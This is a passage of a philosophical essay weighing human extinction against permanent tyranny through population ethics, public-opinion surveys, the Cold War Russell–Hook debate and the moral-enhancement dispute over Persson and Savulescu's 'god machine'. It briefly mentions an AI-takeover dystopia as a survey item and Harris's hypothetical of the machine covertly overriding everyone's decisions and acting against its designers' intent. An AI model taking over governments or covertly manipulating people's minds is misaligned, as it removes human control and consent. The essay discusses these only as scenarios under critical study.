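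But if humanity died out because people stopped having children, those alive now would keep their freedom. The rest of their lives might still be worth 40, allowing for the sadness and hardship of growing old as the population shrinks. Extinction would then be much better than the mild regime.

The strict view also makes a regime's permanence nearly irrelevant, so a million years of the mild regime would be hardly worse than a hundred. Handfield notes in *A good exit* that about a century after a policy is adopted, probably nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. The same would apply to a takeover, so its later subjects could not complain that it had made them worse off, except perhaps those whose lives were worse than never existing.

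The view has even more trouble with the harsh regime if it ignores the misery of people not yet born. Da Silva thinks it is implausible to deny that, other things being equal, we should choose extinction now over a million years of lives not worth living. I agree, and a theory that cannot explain why we should is missing something important.

### Happy lives that count for nothing

The procreation asymmetry holds that creating a miserable life makes the world worse, while creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. This seems to make the mild regime worse than extinction, because a tenth of its subjects are miserable and the lives of the rest do nothing to offset that. By the same reasoning, a free future with even one miserable person would be worse than extinction.

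Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this reasoning is mistaken because it assumes that adding something neutral to something bad can never cancel the badness. People who accept the asymmetry have good reason to reject that assumption.

One of his examples has three possible people.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
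| First | 5 | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | −1 | 5 |

By the asymmetry, the second outcome is not worse than the first, because it adds only two lives worth living. The third seems better than the second, since Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. So the third cannot be worse than the first, even though it adds a miserable life and the good life it adds is supposed to be neutral. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel out bad things.

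We can apply the same argument to the mild regime by comparing it with a world in which the same people all have lives worth 1. In every group of ten, nine people gain 9 each under the regime and one loses 41. If the total gain of 81 outweighs that loss, the regime is better than the comparison world. That world is not worse than extinction, so the regime isn't either.

But the regime is not better than extinction. A world where all these people have lives worth 100 would be better than the regime, and by the asymmetry even that world is no better than extinction. The regime and extinction are not equally good either, because then a slight improvement in the regime would make it better than extinction, which the same argument rules out. So the theory does not rank the two. Someone who denies that small gains for nine people can make up for a terrible loss to the tenth could still rank the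 regime below extinction.

The harsh regime is easier to rank against extinction. A world where everyone had a life worth minus 19 would plausibly be better than the regime, because it would have more total welfare and no inequality. But that world would be worse than extinction, because it would add only miserable lives. The harsh regime must therefore be worse than extinction too.

Greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. Mogensen warns that adding many supposedly neutral lives could cancel values such as the preservation of great art, leaving survival under the mild regime no better than extinction even if it preserved that art.

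He finds the same mistaken assumption in David Benatar's pro-extinctionist argument that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar accepts that a life with a little pleasure and no pain is no worse than never existing. Suppose such a life has 1 unit of pleasure in each of two periods, while another life has 5 units of pleasure in the first period and 1 unit of pain in the second. The second life seems better. If it is, it cannot be worse than never existing, even though it contains pain.

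### Raising the bar for a good life

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of each life before adding up the results. With a critical level of 10, an average life counts for 90 in the free future, −5 under the mild regime and −30 under the harsh one. The mild regime then has a loss ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06, so it is slightly worse than extinction. It would be better than extinction if the critical level were below 5, the average welfare of people living under it.

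The main attraction of these views is that they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because lives barely worth living no longer improve the total. But with the critical level at 10, the mild regime, even though nine in ten of its subjects would have lives worth living, would be worse than the harsh one if it had more than six times as many subjects. I find that about as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

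Animals create another problem for critical-level views. Mogensen thinks most animals probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, even if their lives are worth living. A dictatorship that wiped out the animals in the forests and seas could then count as having improved the world. Some defenders set a lower critical level for animals because animals' lives are less unified over time. But then a large enough number of ants with barely good lives would be better than a flourishing humanity.

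He raises a similar problem for digital minds. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted an economy in which copies of scanned human brains do most of the work, many of them existing for only minutes or hours. If a regime used such a workforce and the copies were content, the total view might rank this outcome very highly. On a critical-level view it could be a catastrophe, since such short lives would probably contain too little welfare to reach the critical level.

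### Giving suffering more weight

Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so it seems to favour extinction over any future with people in it. Mogensen points out that this neglects other animals, which would go on suffering without us. Suppose wild animals would suffer 1,000 units after human extinction, while the harsh regime would cause 27 units of human suffering but painlessly end wild animal life. A negative utilitarian should then prefer the harsh regime to human extinction.

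Few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, but many think suffering deserves some extra weight. In every group of ten under the mild regime, nine people have 90 units of welfare between them and the tenth has minus 40. The bad outweighs the good only if we multiply the bad by more than 2.25. In the study Vinding reported, people on average wanted at least three happy people for every equally unhappy one. That suggests a weight of about three, which would make the mild regime worse than extinction.

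Prioritarianism gives a similar result without singling out suffering. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A life at minus 40 therefore outweighs a life at 40, so any future with labour camps rates worse on this view than on the total view.

Some theories go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that this follows from two claims that many people would find plausible. The first is that some number of long lives of unbroken agony is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough lives that are only just not worth living.

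He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking. The argument then has two steps:

1. One life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a thousand of them, ten billion such lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, and we could match any number of lives of agony in this way. That contradicts the first claim.
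2. For any happy population, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh the happiness. One life of agony is worse than all of those, so it outweighs the happiness too.

If this is right, a future under either regime, or even a free future, would be worse than extinction if one person were tortured throughout their life, however well everyone else lived. Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He notes that its defenders could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that we may doubt anyone will ever endure it. That reply is more plausible for a free future than for a repressed one, because a secure regime with secret prisons is one of the most likely places for such a life to occur.

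We could instead deny that all populations are comparable, but this only weakens the conclusion. Some number of lives of agony, though perhaps more than one, would still outweigh any amount of happiness, and a regime that lasted a million years might produce that many.

One could also reject the second claim and hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. In his 2023 report, Mogensen describes a version of the total view on which "higher" goods always take priority over "lower" pleasures. If freedom is among the higher goods, a small free community would be better than a dictatorship that gave its subjects only comfort, however many there were. But on the same view, a regime could be excused because its few rulers enjoyed the higher goods, even if billions of subjects had lives slightly worse than nothing.

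In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, the city's happiness depends on keeping one child in abject misery, and some citizens walk away when they learn this. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because what the city does to the child is wrong, which would make the story weaker support than it may seem for giving suffering overriding weight. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and Omelas's happiness does not depend on her misery, he no longer thinks the city's happiness is too little to justify letting her suffering continue. Similarly, our horror at a regime that lives off its prisoners is good evidence that its rulers act wrongly, but weaker evidence that extinction would be better.

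### Averages and equality

The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, including people who are already dead. If past lives averaged 20, a future under the mild regime would bring the average down, so extinction would be better. But nearly all the creatures that have ever lived were wild animals. If we include them and the past average falls to minus 30, even the harsh regime would raise the average, so it would rank above extinction.

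Parfit used a dictatorship to make this objection. In his case "Hell Three", sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and would make any children these people have suffer slightly less. The average view implies that it would be better if these people had children. Parfit also argued that research into ancient Egypt should not affect our decisions about having children, as it could if the average included the welfare of people long dead.

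Most philosophers who study population ethics find the verdict on Hell Three extremely implausible, but other people may not. In a study Mogensen conducted with colleagues, people who looked at concrete examples of possible populations tended to think it good to add people with miserable lives when this raised the average. When the question was abstract, they leaned towards calling it bad, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad, 4 was neutral and 7 was very good.

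"Variable value" views work like the total view when few people exist and like the average view when very many do. Since so many people and animals have already lived, these views have most of the average view's problems here.

Egalitarians have a separate reason to dislike both regimes. If it is bad each time one person is worse off than another through no fault of their own, extinction is best for equality, because it prevents all future cases. The harsh regime is worse for equality than the mild one, since its rulers and subjects are 100 units apart rather than 50. But a regime that made everyone equally miserable would do as well as extinction. It would do better on the version of egalitarianism that Mogensen attributes to Gustaf Arrhenius, which counts each relation of equality as a positive good. So equality can be only part of what makes a future good or bad.

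### Reasons that are not about welfare

Samuel Scheffler argues that many ordinary activities matter to us partly because we expect other people to value similar things after we are gone. A cancer researcher or a composer who knew that humanity would end soon might see much less point in continuing their work. James Lenman compares our dismay at this prospect to that of someone who hoped to have children and learns they cannot. Jonathan Bennett thought we have no duty to possible people to create them, but that it would still be a great shame if the human adventure ended with important business unfinished.

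Some projects would end even if humanity survived. Families, languages and perhaps mathematics could continue under a mild dictatorship, but independent journalism would end, just as it would in extinction. A mathematician might therefore think the regime much better than extinction, while a dissident might see little difference. A priest might even rather see the church disappear than have the state use it for propaganda.

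Handfield thinks that people's projects provide the most powerful reasons to prolong the species, but that these reasons have special force for the last few generations. Some generation has to be the last, so delaying extinction only changes whose projects it cuts short. He predicts that our descendants will eventually face a tragic conflict, with strong personal reasons to continue the species even though it would be impartially better for humanity to end. The harsh regime could cause this conflict much sooner. Parents living under it might want grandchildren to carry on their traditions, while knowing that the grandchildren's lives would probably be worse than not existing.

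Johann Frick argues that humanity is worth conserving for its own sake because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. This argument could favour survival under either regime. But Mogensen replies that we have reason to conserve only what is valuable on the whole. If humanity's future contained so much suffering that even the total view favoured extinction, that would be strong evidence that humanity was not valuable on the whole.

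The ranking also depends on what we are trying to conserve. *‘Humanity’*, an essay on what the word means, argues that whether we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we value about humans. A regime that bred its subjects to be incapable of independent thought might preserve the species but destroy what Frick values in it.

### What people could reasonably reject

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns assesses extinction using contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause pain and early death, and traumatise people who knew it was coming. She thinks contractualists can accept only the last two. On this view, extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely stopped having children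 and nobody suffered for it.

Under contractualism, lasting repression differs from extinction because its victims in every generation exist and have reason to object. A contractualist can therefore condemn even a mild dictatorship while accepting voluntary extinction.

Comparing repression with painless killing is harder. Contractualists usually compare individual objections rather than adding them up, so it may not matter that the regime wrongs trillions of people and the killing wrongs only eight billion. A person facing decades in a labour camp may have a stronger objection than a person facing a painless death, but most of the mild regime's subjects do not have a stronger objection. Contractualism is also a theory about which acts are wrong, so it does not rank the futures themselves.

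In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and Frick that merely possible people could have a claim to exist. If they do, extinction gives far more people grounds for complaint. But that would not improve either regime's ranking much, since a claim to exist is presumably a claim to a good life, and hardly anyone would want to be born into a labour camp.

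### Contented stagnation

Perfectionists value achievement for its own sake, in fields such as science, art and politics. They can therefore object to a tyranny in which everyone is happy but nobody accomplishes anything. Whether they rank that tyranny as worse than extinction depends on how they combine the value of achievements across history.

Suppose past generations achieved 50 units each, and each generation under a contented but stagnant tyranny would achieve 5. If we add achievements together, the tyranny is better than extinction, because each generation adds 5 units. If only the highest achievements count, the two are equally good, since the tyranny never surpasses the past. Mogensen thinks Parfit relied on this method when he argued that believers in ideal goods should fear extinction. If we average achievements across generations, the tyranny is worse than extinction, because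 it pulls the average below 50.

Mogensen, following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, finds averaging more plausible for achievement than for welfare. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career would arguably have been greater if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*, even though his later films were genuine achievements. Similarly, humanity might do better to end at its height than to continue for a million mediocre years. Mogensen compares this to Achilles' preference for a short, glorious life over a long, comfortable one.

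Perfectionism does not always count against tyranny. If achievement were all that mattered, a cruel regime that built great observatories could be better than a free society that spent centuries on amusement.

Hurka's version of the theory has a further difficulty, because it defines excellence as the full development of human nature. Mogensen gives the example of the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, descendants of ours who have evolved to be physically and intellectually feeble. They don't fail to develop their nature, because their nature no longer includes the higher faculties. A regime that bred curiosity out of its subjects could use the same excuse, which suggests that the definition is flawed.

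### What people judge

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction about how most people would compare the two catastrophes. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity as second, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Those who chose the last two considered extinction "uniquely bad".

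The study included 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Some participants saw the basic question and others saw one of four variations.

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
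| Survival leads to a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit predicted, most people disagreed with him, at least on the basic question. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths, which would explain why more of them found extinction uniquely bad when people were sterilized rather than killed, or when the victims were zebras. But in the American sample, the difference between the sterilization version and the basic question was not statistically significant. Among 196 Oxford students, 37 percent of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad on the basic question, and 77 percent did when survival led to utopia.

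The utopian version is the most relevant to repression because it suggests that people think extinction is worse when they expect a better future. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78 percent called extinction bad, and those who expected a better future tended to think it worse (correlation 0.51). People who expected permanent tyranny might therefore think extinction much less bad, but the researchers did not test a version in which survivors lived under a dictatorship.

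More recent surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), found that 66 to 70 percent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 6 and 10 percent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered a painless one bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two fit further-loss views better than equivalence views, and a dictatorship might also destroy that progress and violate that duty without killing anyone.

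Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, came closer to comparing extinction with repression. In October 2023 they asked 396 registered American voters and 118 AI experts about 18 possible harms from advanced AI, including extinction and dystopia. In the dystopia, AI takes over from the world's governments and imposes a system that most people find unacceptable, perhaps with constant surveillance and a ban on religion. Participants rated each harm's likelihood and impact separately.

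Experts and voters both considered extinction, dystopia and the collapse of civilization less likely than the other harms but more serious. People who gave dystopia a high impact rating also tended to give extinction one, with a correlation of 0.73 among experts and 0.66 among voters. This correlation does not show which of the two people think is worse. The impact scale also stopped at "catastrophic", so someone who gave both outcomes the highest rating could not rank one above the other. The question did not specify that the dystopia would be permanent, and people might well prefer a few decades of dystopia to extinction but not a million years of it.

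## Whether survival without freedom is worth having

During the Cold War, it looked as if governments might have to choose between extinction and lasting repression. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building hydrogen bombs, and many people in the West feared that giving up those weapons would let communism take over the world. Several well-known philosophers publicly debated which outcome would be worse.

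### Jaspers and the two dangers

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave a radio talk about the atomic bomb in 1956 and published a long book on it, *The Future of Mankind*, two years later. Andrén (2019), in *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*, explains that Jaspers thought humanity was likely to destroy itself. But Jaspers refused to accept totalitarian rule in exchange for survival, and Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, reads him as giving the two dangers equal weight.

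Jaspers believed that a truly human life has to be free. He wrote that people can risk and sacrifice "all life", and not only their own, for the sake of "the life that is worth living". This is a higher standard than the neutral level. If a clerk in a dictatorship gets more good from family and work than harm from fear and censorship, the clerk's life is worth living by the usual test, but Jaspers would probably call it mere life. By his standard, a regime that permanently took away everyone's freedom would end all worthwhile life on Earth, and so would fit the wording of Persson and Savulescu's definition of ultimate harm, even if most of its subjects were glad to be alive.

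That is hard to accept. If the clerk wants to go on living and has good reasons to, it seems that something worth having would be lost if the clerk died. But Jaspers also had a reason that does not depend on the higher bar. He expected life under complete totalitarian rule to be "an artificial horror", quite unlike the life of animals in nature. That prediction could be right about some regimes and wrong about others.

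His talk of sacrifice raises another problem. A soldier who dies for a free country leaves behind people who can live in it, but if everyone dies in a nuclear war, nobody is left to benefit from the sacrifice. Similarly, as Bousquet explains, the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who greatly admired Jaspers's book, argued in 1961 that nuclear war would rule out a meaningful death because it would destroy posterity. Jaspers's view therefore makes more sense as a defence of risking extinction to stay free than of choosing certain extinction, because people who take the risk may survive and be free.

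In *Atomic Warfare and the End of Humanity*, Agamben (2023) discusses the French writer Maurice Blanchot's criticism of Jaspers's book, and finds it peculiar that Jaspers treats Soviet rule as a danger as deadly as the bomb. The Soviet Union of 1958 does seem a lesser danger than nuclear annihilation, since Stalin had died five years earlier and the regime had softened. But Jaspers was comparing the bomb with total rule in its most complete form, which no country had fully achieved.

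The comparison is more convincing if the regime is permanent, and Jaspers had thought about permanence since the end of the Second World War. In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt*, quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he imagines a dictatorship conquering the English-speaking world from within. Foreign armies had freed Germany, but after such a conquest "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation". Jaspers still believed that people cannot be enslaved forever, but he called this a very distant comfort, comparable to Plato's idea that everything possible will happen somewhere over infinite time.

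### Russell, Hook and the hope of recovery

In 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued with the American philosopher Sidney Hook in the magazine *The New Leader*. In a handwritten note in the Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 77838* (2004), Russell described the question as whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory.

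Russell recalls in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought Russian rule over the world would be worse than the end of the human race. Russell replied that we do not know the future, which may be immensely better than the past as long as humanity survives. He gave the example of the Mongol Empire, where Genghis Khan's rule was horrible and Kublai Khan's, only a generation later, was admirable.

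Russell admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, so history could not decide the matter. He argued instead that any chance of a better world depends on hope, and that we should therefore prefer the hopeful view. He conceded that this "was not a logical argument", but thought most people would find it convincing.

The argument from an unknown future relies almost entirely on tyranny being temporary. If a permanent harsh tyranny is worth minus 20, extinction 0 and a free future 100, survival is better than extinction only if people have more than a one in six chance of becoming free soon. Russell shows that this chance is above zero but never estimates it, and a chance just above zero is enough only if the tyranny would be close to neutral.

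Kublai was a better ruler than Genghis, but he inherited the Mongol empire rather than overthrowing it, so the example is slightly different from what Russell needed. Suppose the harsh tyranny, worth −20, could soften into a mild one worth 5 but could never end. Survival would then be better than extinction only if the chance of softening were above 80 percent, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−20) = 0. The possibility of a milder tyranny is therefore a much weaker reason to prefer survival than the possibility of freedom.

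The Soviet Union's breakup 33 years after the exchange gives Russell only weak support. Hook feared a Soviet world government, which might have lasted longer because its officials would have had no freer countries to envy.

If we knew that a tyranny would never end or soften, we would know the part of the future that Russell said we could not know. He could correctly reply that nobody is ever certain of this, but a little doubt may not be enough to make survival better than extinction. A 5 percent chance of a free future is far too small to do so under the harsh tyranny, though it would be just enough if the tyranny were worth only minus 5.

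Hope can be a good reason to keep resisting, because people who give up have no chance of success. But it is not evidence that resistance will succeed, so it does not fill this gap. Hook could also have appealed to the hope that the West would stay free without a war.

The remaining case for survival under a permanent tyranny is the value of the lives people would lead there. Parents would still love their children, and some people would enjoy their work or their friends. Russell's account of the dispute doesn't mention this value, though nothing else could make a hopeless future better than extinction. Whether it would be enough depends on how bad those lives would be in other respects.

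Four years later, Hook (1962) called the idea that the West could only fight a nuclear war or surrender "patently absurd", since it was doing neither. He thought the balance of terror might last until both sides agreed to disarm under proper controls. He also warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". These are reasonable points about policy, but they don't show which outcome would be worse.

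### Rakić's argument about freedom

The same disagreement reappeared in bioethics half a century later. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that if moral enhancement ever became safe and effective, it should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), Rakić proposed making it voluntary. His reason, quoted in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, was that compulsion might make us more confident that humanity will survive, but only by giving up a key element of "our specifically human existence".

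Rakić and Ćirković turned this into a broader argument about existential risk in 2016, which we can set out in four steps:

1. Freedom is an essential part of being human.
2. Losing freedom, even partly, therefore does a degree of existential harm to a person.
3. Threats to freedom are therefore existential risks.
4. People should therefore avoid the "survival at any cost bias", which would lead them to give up freedom just to make survival more likely.

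The claim that freedom is essential could mean that a being without it is not human, or that freedom matters enormously to human beings. The first reading is false. Slaves and political prisoners have lost most of their freedom, and they are as human as anyone else. If they were not, it would be hard to explain why enslaving them is so wrong. The second reading is plausible, but it does not establish how much of a life's value depends on freedom.

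Rakić and Ćirković's account counts too many losses of freedom as existential harm. They say that losing freedom "to some extent" is enough, but speed limits and compulsory schooling do that too. They note that democracies also have some illiberal laws, and they do not regard every such law as totalitarian. They would need to explain which losses of freedom harm somebody's humanity and which are ordinary restrictions.

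The biggest problem is that the argument moves from existential harm to existential risk, although "existential" means something different in each. When Rakić and Ćirković say that a person suffers existential harm, they mean that the person loses part of what makes a life human. An existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, is a threat to most or all of humanity's future. Something can do terrible harm to every living person without threatening that future.

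Suppose a world tyranny enslaves all eight billion people for 30 years, then falls, and humanity recovers completely. Everyone alive has suffered existential harm in the personal sense, but humanity has lost only a tiny part of a future that might last a million years. Conversely, if everyone decided not to have children, humanity would lose its whole future even though nobody had taken away anyone's freedom.

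The argument's conclusion about existential risk depends on two further premises: that nearly everyone would lose their freedom for nearly all of the remaining future, and that freedom accounts for most of the value of a human life. If a free life is worth 100 and freedom contributes 30 of that, a permanent world tyranny that took away only freedom would remove 30 percent of the future's value. This would be an enormous loss, but not an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of 50 percent. If freedom contributed 95, the tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even at a threshold of 90 percent.

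Rakić and Ćirković sometimes write as if all the value of survival came from freedom. They say that if the human species survived by losing its humanness, its survival would be "an oxymoron". On that view, a completely unfree future would be no better than extinction. But they also say that totalitarianism does less harm than extinction. Both views can be true only if totalitarian states leave people some freedom, or if humanness includes other things that totalitarianism does not destroy.

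Rakić and Ćirković make a better connection between individual freedom and humanity's future in a note in the same paper. They observe that if a mechanism of repression persists, the probability that someone will use it disastrously grows with time, even if nobody abuses it at first. Suppose a government sets up a system for controlling people's motives, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a tyrant gains control of it. The chance of this happening is about 10 percent within a century and about 63 percent within a thousand years. If the tyrant could then use the system to rule forever, it would be an existential risk. This is a good reason to fear such systems that doesn't require any theory about what makes us human.

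Rakić is right that survival is not worth having under all conditions, but few people disagree. Persson and Savulescu are an odd target, since they too would prefer a painless end to humanity to a hellish future. They disagree with Rakić about how much freedom compulsory enhancement would take away, and how much that would matter.

### Whether freedom of the will comes in degrees

*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* also summarises Persson and Savulescu's reply to Rakić. They argue that nobody has a will free from the laws of physics and biology, so compulsory enhancement could not take such a will away. It would be one more cause influencing what people choose. We did not choose our disgust at eating faeces or our aversion to hurting others, but we are better off with them. Persson and Savulescu conclude that some involuntary limits on our freedom are good for us.

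This reply shows that enhancement isn't objectionable just because it causes people to want certain things, but not that every cause is equally acceptable. Nobody designed our disgust to control us, whereas a government would design a compulsory drug for that purpose. Even someone who thinks every choice has a cause can object to a government deciding what the causes will be.

Savulescu, Douglas and Persson argue in *Reply to Commentaries* that moral enhancement can restrict the freedom to do wrong and still preserve autonomy, the ability to govern one's own life. They think this is most plausible when the person chooses the treatment autonomously and it weakens a desire that was interfering with their autonomy. For example, a man who hates his violent urges might take a drug to reduce them. Compulsory enhancement would not meet the first condition, but they add that enhancement could sometimes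 be justified even if it undermined autonomy.

In *Moral Bioenhancement and Free Will* (2017), Rakić answers Persson and Savulescu by accepting that political freedom comes in degrees but arguing that people either have freedom of the will or they don't. If somebody else manipulates a person's will, even to prevent only a few acts, Rakić thinks the person has lost what we experience as free will.

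This conclusion does not follow from a threshold alone. Competence to make a will usually depends on passing a threshold, but an elderly woman who becomes a little forgetful can still be well above it. Likewise, people who cannot decide to commit murder might still have more than enough control over their choices to count as having free will. Rakić also needs the claim that any outside manipulation, however small, puts people below the threshold.

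That claim is hard to reconcile with Rakić's support for compulsory moral education. Parents and teachers shape children's motives long before the children can consent. They do some of this by giving reasons, but a two-year-old learns not to bite other children mostly from approval and disapproval. If this is compatible with free will, outside influence on motives does not always destroy it. Rakić could say that education leaves children able to reject what they have learned, whereas enhancement would not. But whether that is true depends on how strong the enhancement is, which is again a matter of degree.

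The distinction between political freedom and free will also limits how far Rakić's argument applies to repression. Most dictatorships take away political freedom. They imprison people for publishing a newspaper, but they can't stop anyone from wanting to publish one. By his own account, these regimes reduce political freedom, which comes in degrees, and leave free will intact. The threshold argument applies only to a regime that controls what people want, perhaps with drugs or brain implants.

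In a later paper, *A Future Political Framework for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Rakić and Ćirković say that even if nobody has free will, believing that we have it is central to human identity, so we should at least preserve that belief. This argument gives us no reason to object to secret manipulation, because a regime that altered people's desires without their noticing would leave them as confident of their free will as ever. But such a regime would arguably be worse than one that did so openly, because nobody would know there was anything to resist.

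### The god machine

In 2012, Savulescu and Persson proposed a thought experiment that tests these views about freedom. In it, a supercomputer called the "god machine" monitors everyone's mental states. If somebody is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes their mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It does not interfere with lesser wrongs such as petty theft.

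In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) don't expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They also deny that it would be moral enhancement, because it would not improve people's motives. But they think it would be justified. It would make murder and torture, which laws already forbid, impossible. They think this would limit people's freedom only slightly, and although they count any interference with freedom as bad in itself, they think murder and torture are far worse.

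*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Savulescu and Persson's claim that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom. The philosopher David DeGrazia likewise warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, because it also matters a great deal that people behave well, regardless of how freely they act.

Persson and Savulescu also argue that most people would act as freely as before. Someone who decides, for the usual reasons, not to commit a murder makes the same decision whether or not the machine would have prevented the opposite one. Harris compares this to staying in a room without knowing that the door is locked, and says that you are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but reply that if you wanted to stay anyway, you stay freely.

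Harris (2016) answers in *Moral Blindness* that people can lose something valuable even if they never try to use it. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you lose the freedom to leave, which you were proud of having, even if you never travel or find out. He also imagines the machine wiping out his ability to speak Italian while he sleeps, and thinks this would harm him even if he never again had a reason to speak it.

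Persson and Savulescu are right that a person can act freely without having an alternative, and Harris is right that losing an alternative can still be a loss. But Harris's examples are of abilities that are good to have, and it is much less clear that anyone is worse off for being unable to torture a child.

Rakić and Ćirković say that "police machine" would be a better name, because the God of the Jewish, Christian and Islamic traditions leaves people free to sin. In his 2017 paper, Rakić also cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compares people under the machine to slaves with a powerful master. Even if the master is kind, they are subject to his will. Suppose the machine only ever intervenes against one person in a thousand. The other 999 have lost almost nothing if freedom means that nobody interferes with us, but all one thousand have lost their freedom if it means that nobody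 can interfere with us at will.

We can measure how bad this loss is by asking what risk of extinction people would accept to avoid it. Suppose a free world is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and life under the machine is as good as life in the free world except for the loss of freedom, leaving aside the benefit of preventing murders. Someone who would accept at most a 1 percent risk of painless extinction to avoid the machine values the world with it at 99. Someone who thought that losing free will in Rakić's sense was as bad as extinction should accept a risk of almost 100 percent. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that most people think this loss of freedom is far less bad than the loss of humanity's future.

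A machine that also prevented people from deciding to criticise the government would be far worse. It could make a dictatorship last much longer than surveillance can, because the regime would no longer depend on its enforcers' willingness to obey. Soldiers who couldn't decide to disobey would never refuse to shoot. The main danger of the god machine therefore lies in who controls it and what they forbid.

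Harris asks how anyone could regulate or challenge the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that a democratically elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But they would make some rules irrevocable, such as the one against killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented. If members of the assembly were about to change such a rule, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, such as Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

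The people who write the irrevocable rules can make mistakes too. If Europeans had built the machine in the seventeenth century, they might well have included blasphemy among the gravest wrongs, and nobody since could have decided to commit it or to change the rule. That would be lasting repression, even though the builders meant well and most people at the time approved. A short list that covers murder and torture is much safer, but the machine would enforce a bad list just as reliably.

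Harris adds that a machine that could make moral distinctions would have to think for itself, and might reach conclusions its designers never intended. He imagines it deciding that the pleasures of sight lead people into temptation, and arranging for all future children to be born blind. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the machine might malfunction and say only that it might be more reliable than a God who permits atrocities, which is not much reassurance when the machine can change everyone's mind.

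Savulescu and Persson also consider letting people choose whether to connect themselves to the machine. Rakić objects that they could never disconnect, so only the first decision would be voluntary. He compares those who make that decision to people misled into supporting totalitarian movements. A right to disconnect would answer this objection, but anyone planning a murder could then disconnect first.

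### Extinction, totalitarianism or enhancement

Rakić and Ćirković describe the future as a "trilemma" with three broad outcomes. Humanity could go extinct, accept totalitarian rule that prevents extinction by punishing dangerous behaviour, or become morally enhanced. They put compulsory enhancement in a grey area between totalitarianism and enhancement, and recommend the voluntary kind.

They concede that we might "assign higher value" to life under totalitarian rule than to no life at all. But they think the choice is so repugnant that we should look for an alternative. This is good advice for anyone who has time to look. Parents who could afford only one of two operations for their child should try to raise more money, but they would still need to know which operation mattered more in case they failed.

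Rakić and Ćirković say in a note that enhancement might significantly lower the risks but would not guarantee safety, and they do not claim that it would make the question unnecessary. Suppose it reduced the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent and the risk of permanent totalitarianism from 20 to 15 percent. People would still have to decide how much effort to put into reducing each remaining risk, and that depends partly on how bad the two outcomes are.

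Voluntary enhancement may also fail to reach the most dangerous people. If ten people want to release a deadly virus and refuse treatment, enhancing everybody else does not change what those ten want. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* suggests that the benefits could still spread to them, through a moral equivalent of herd immunity. Good and bad behaviour can pass from person to person, so if enough people accepted enhancement, even those who refused it might behave better.

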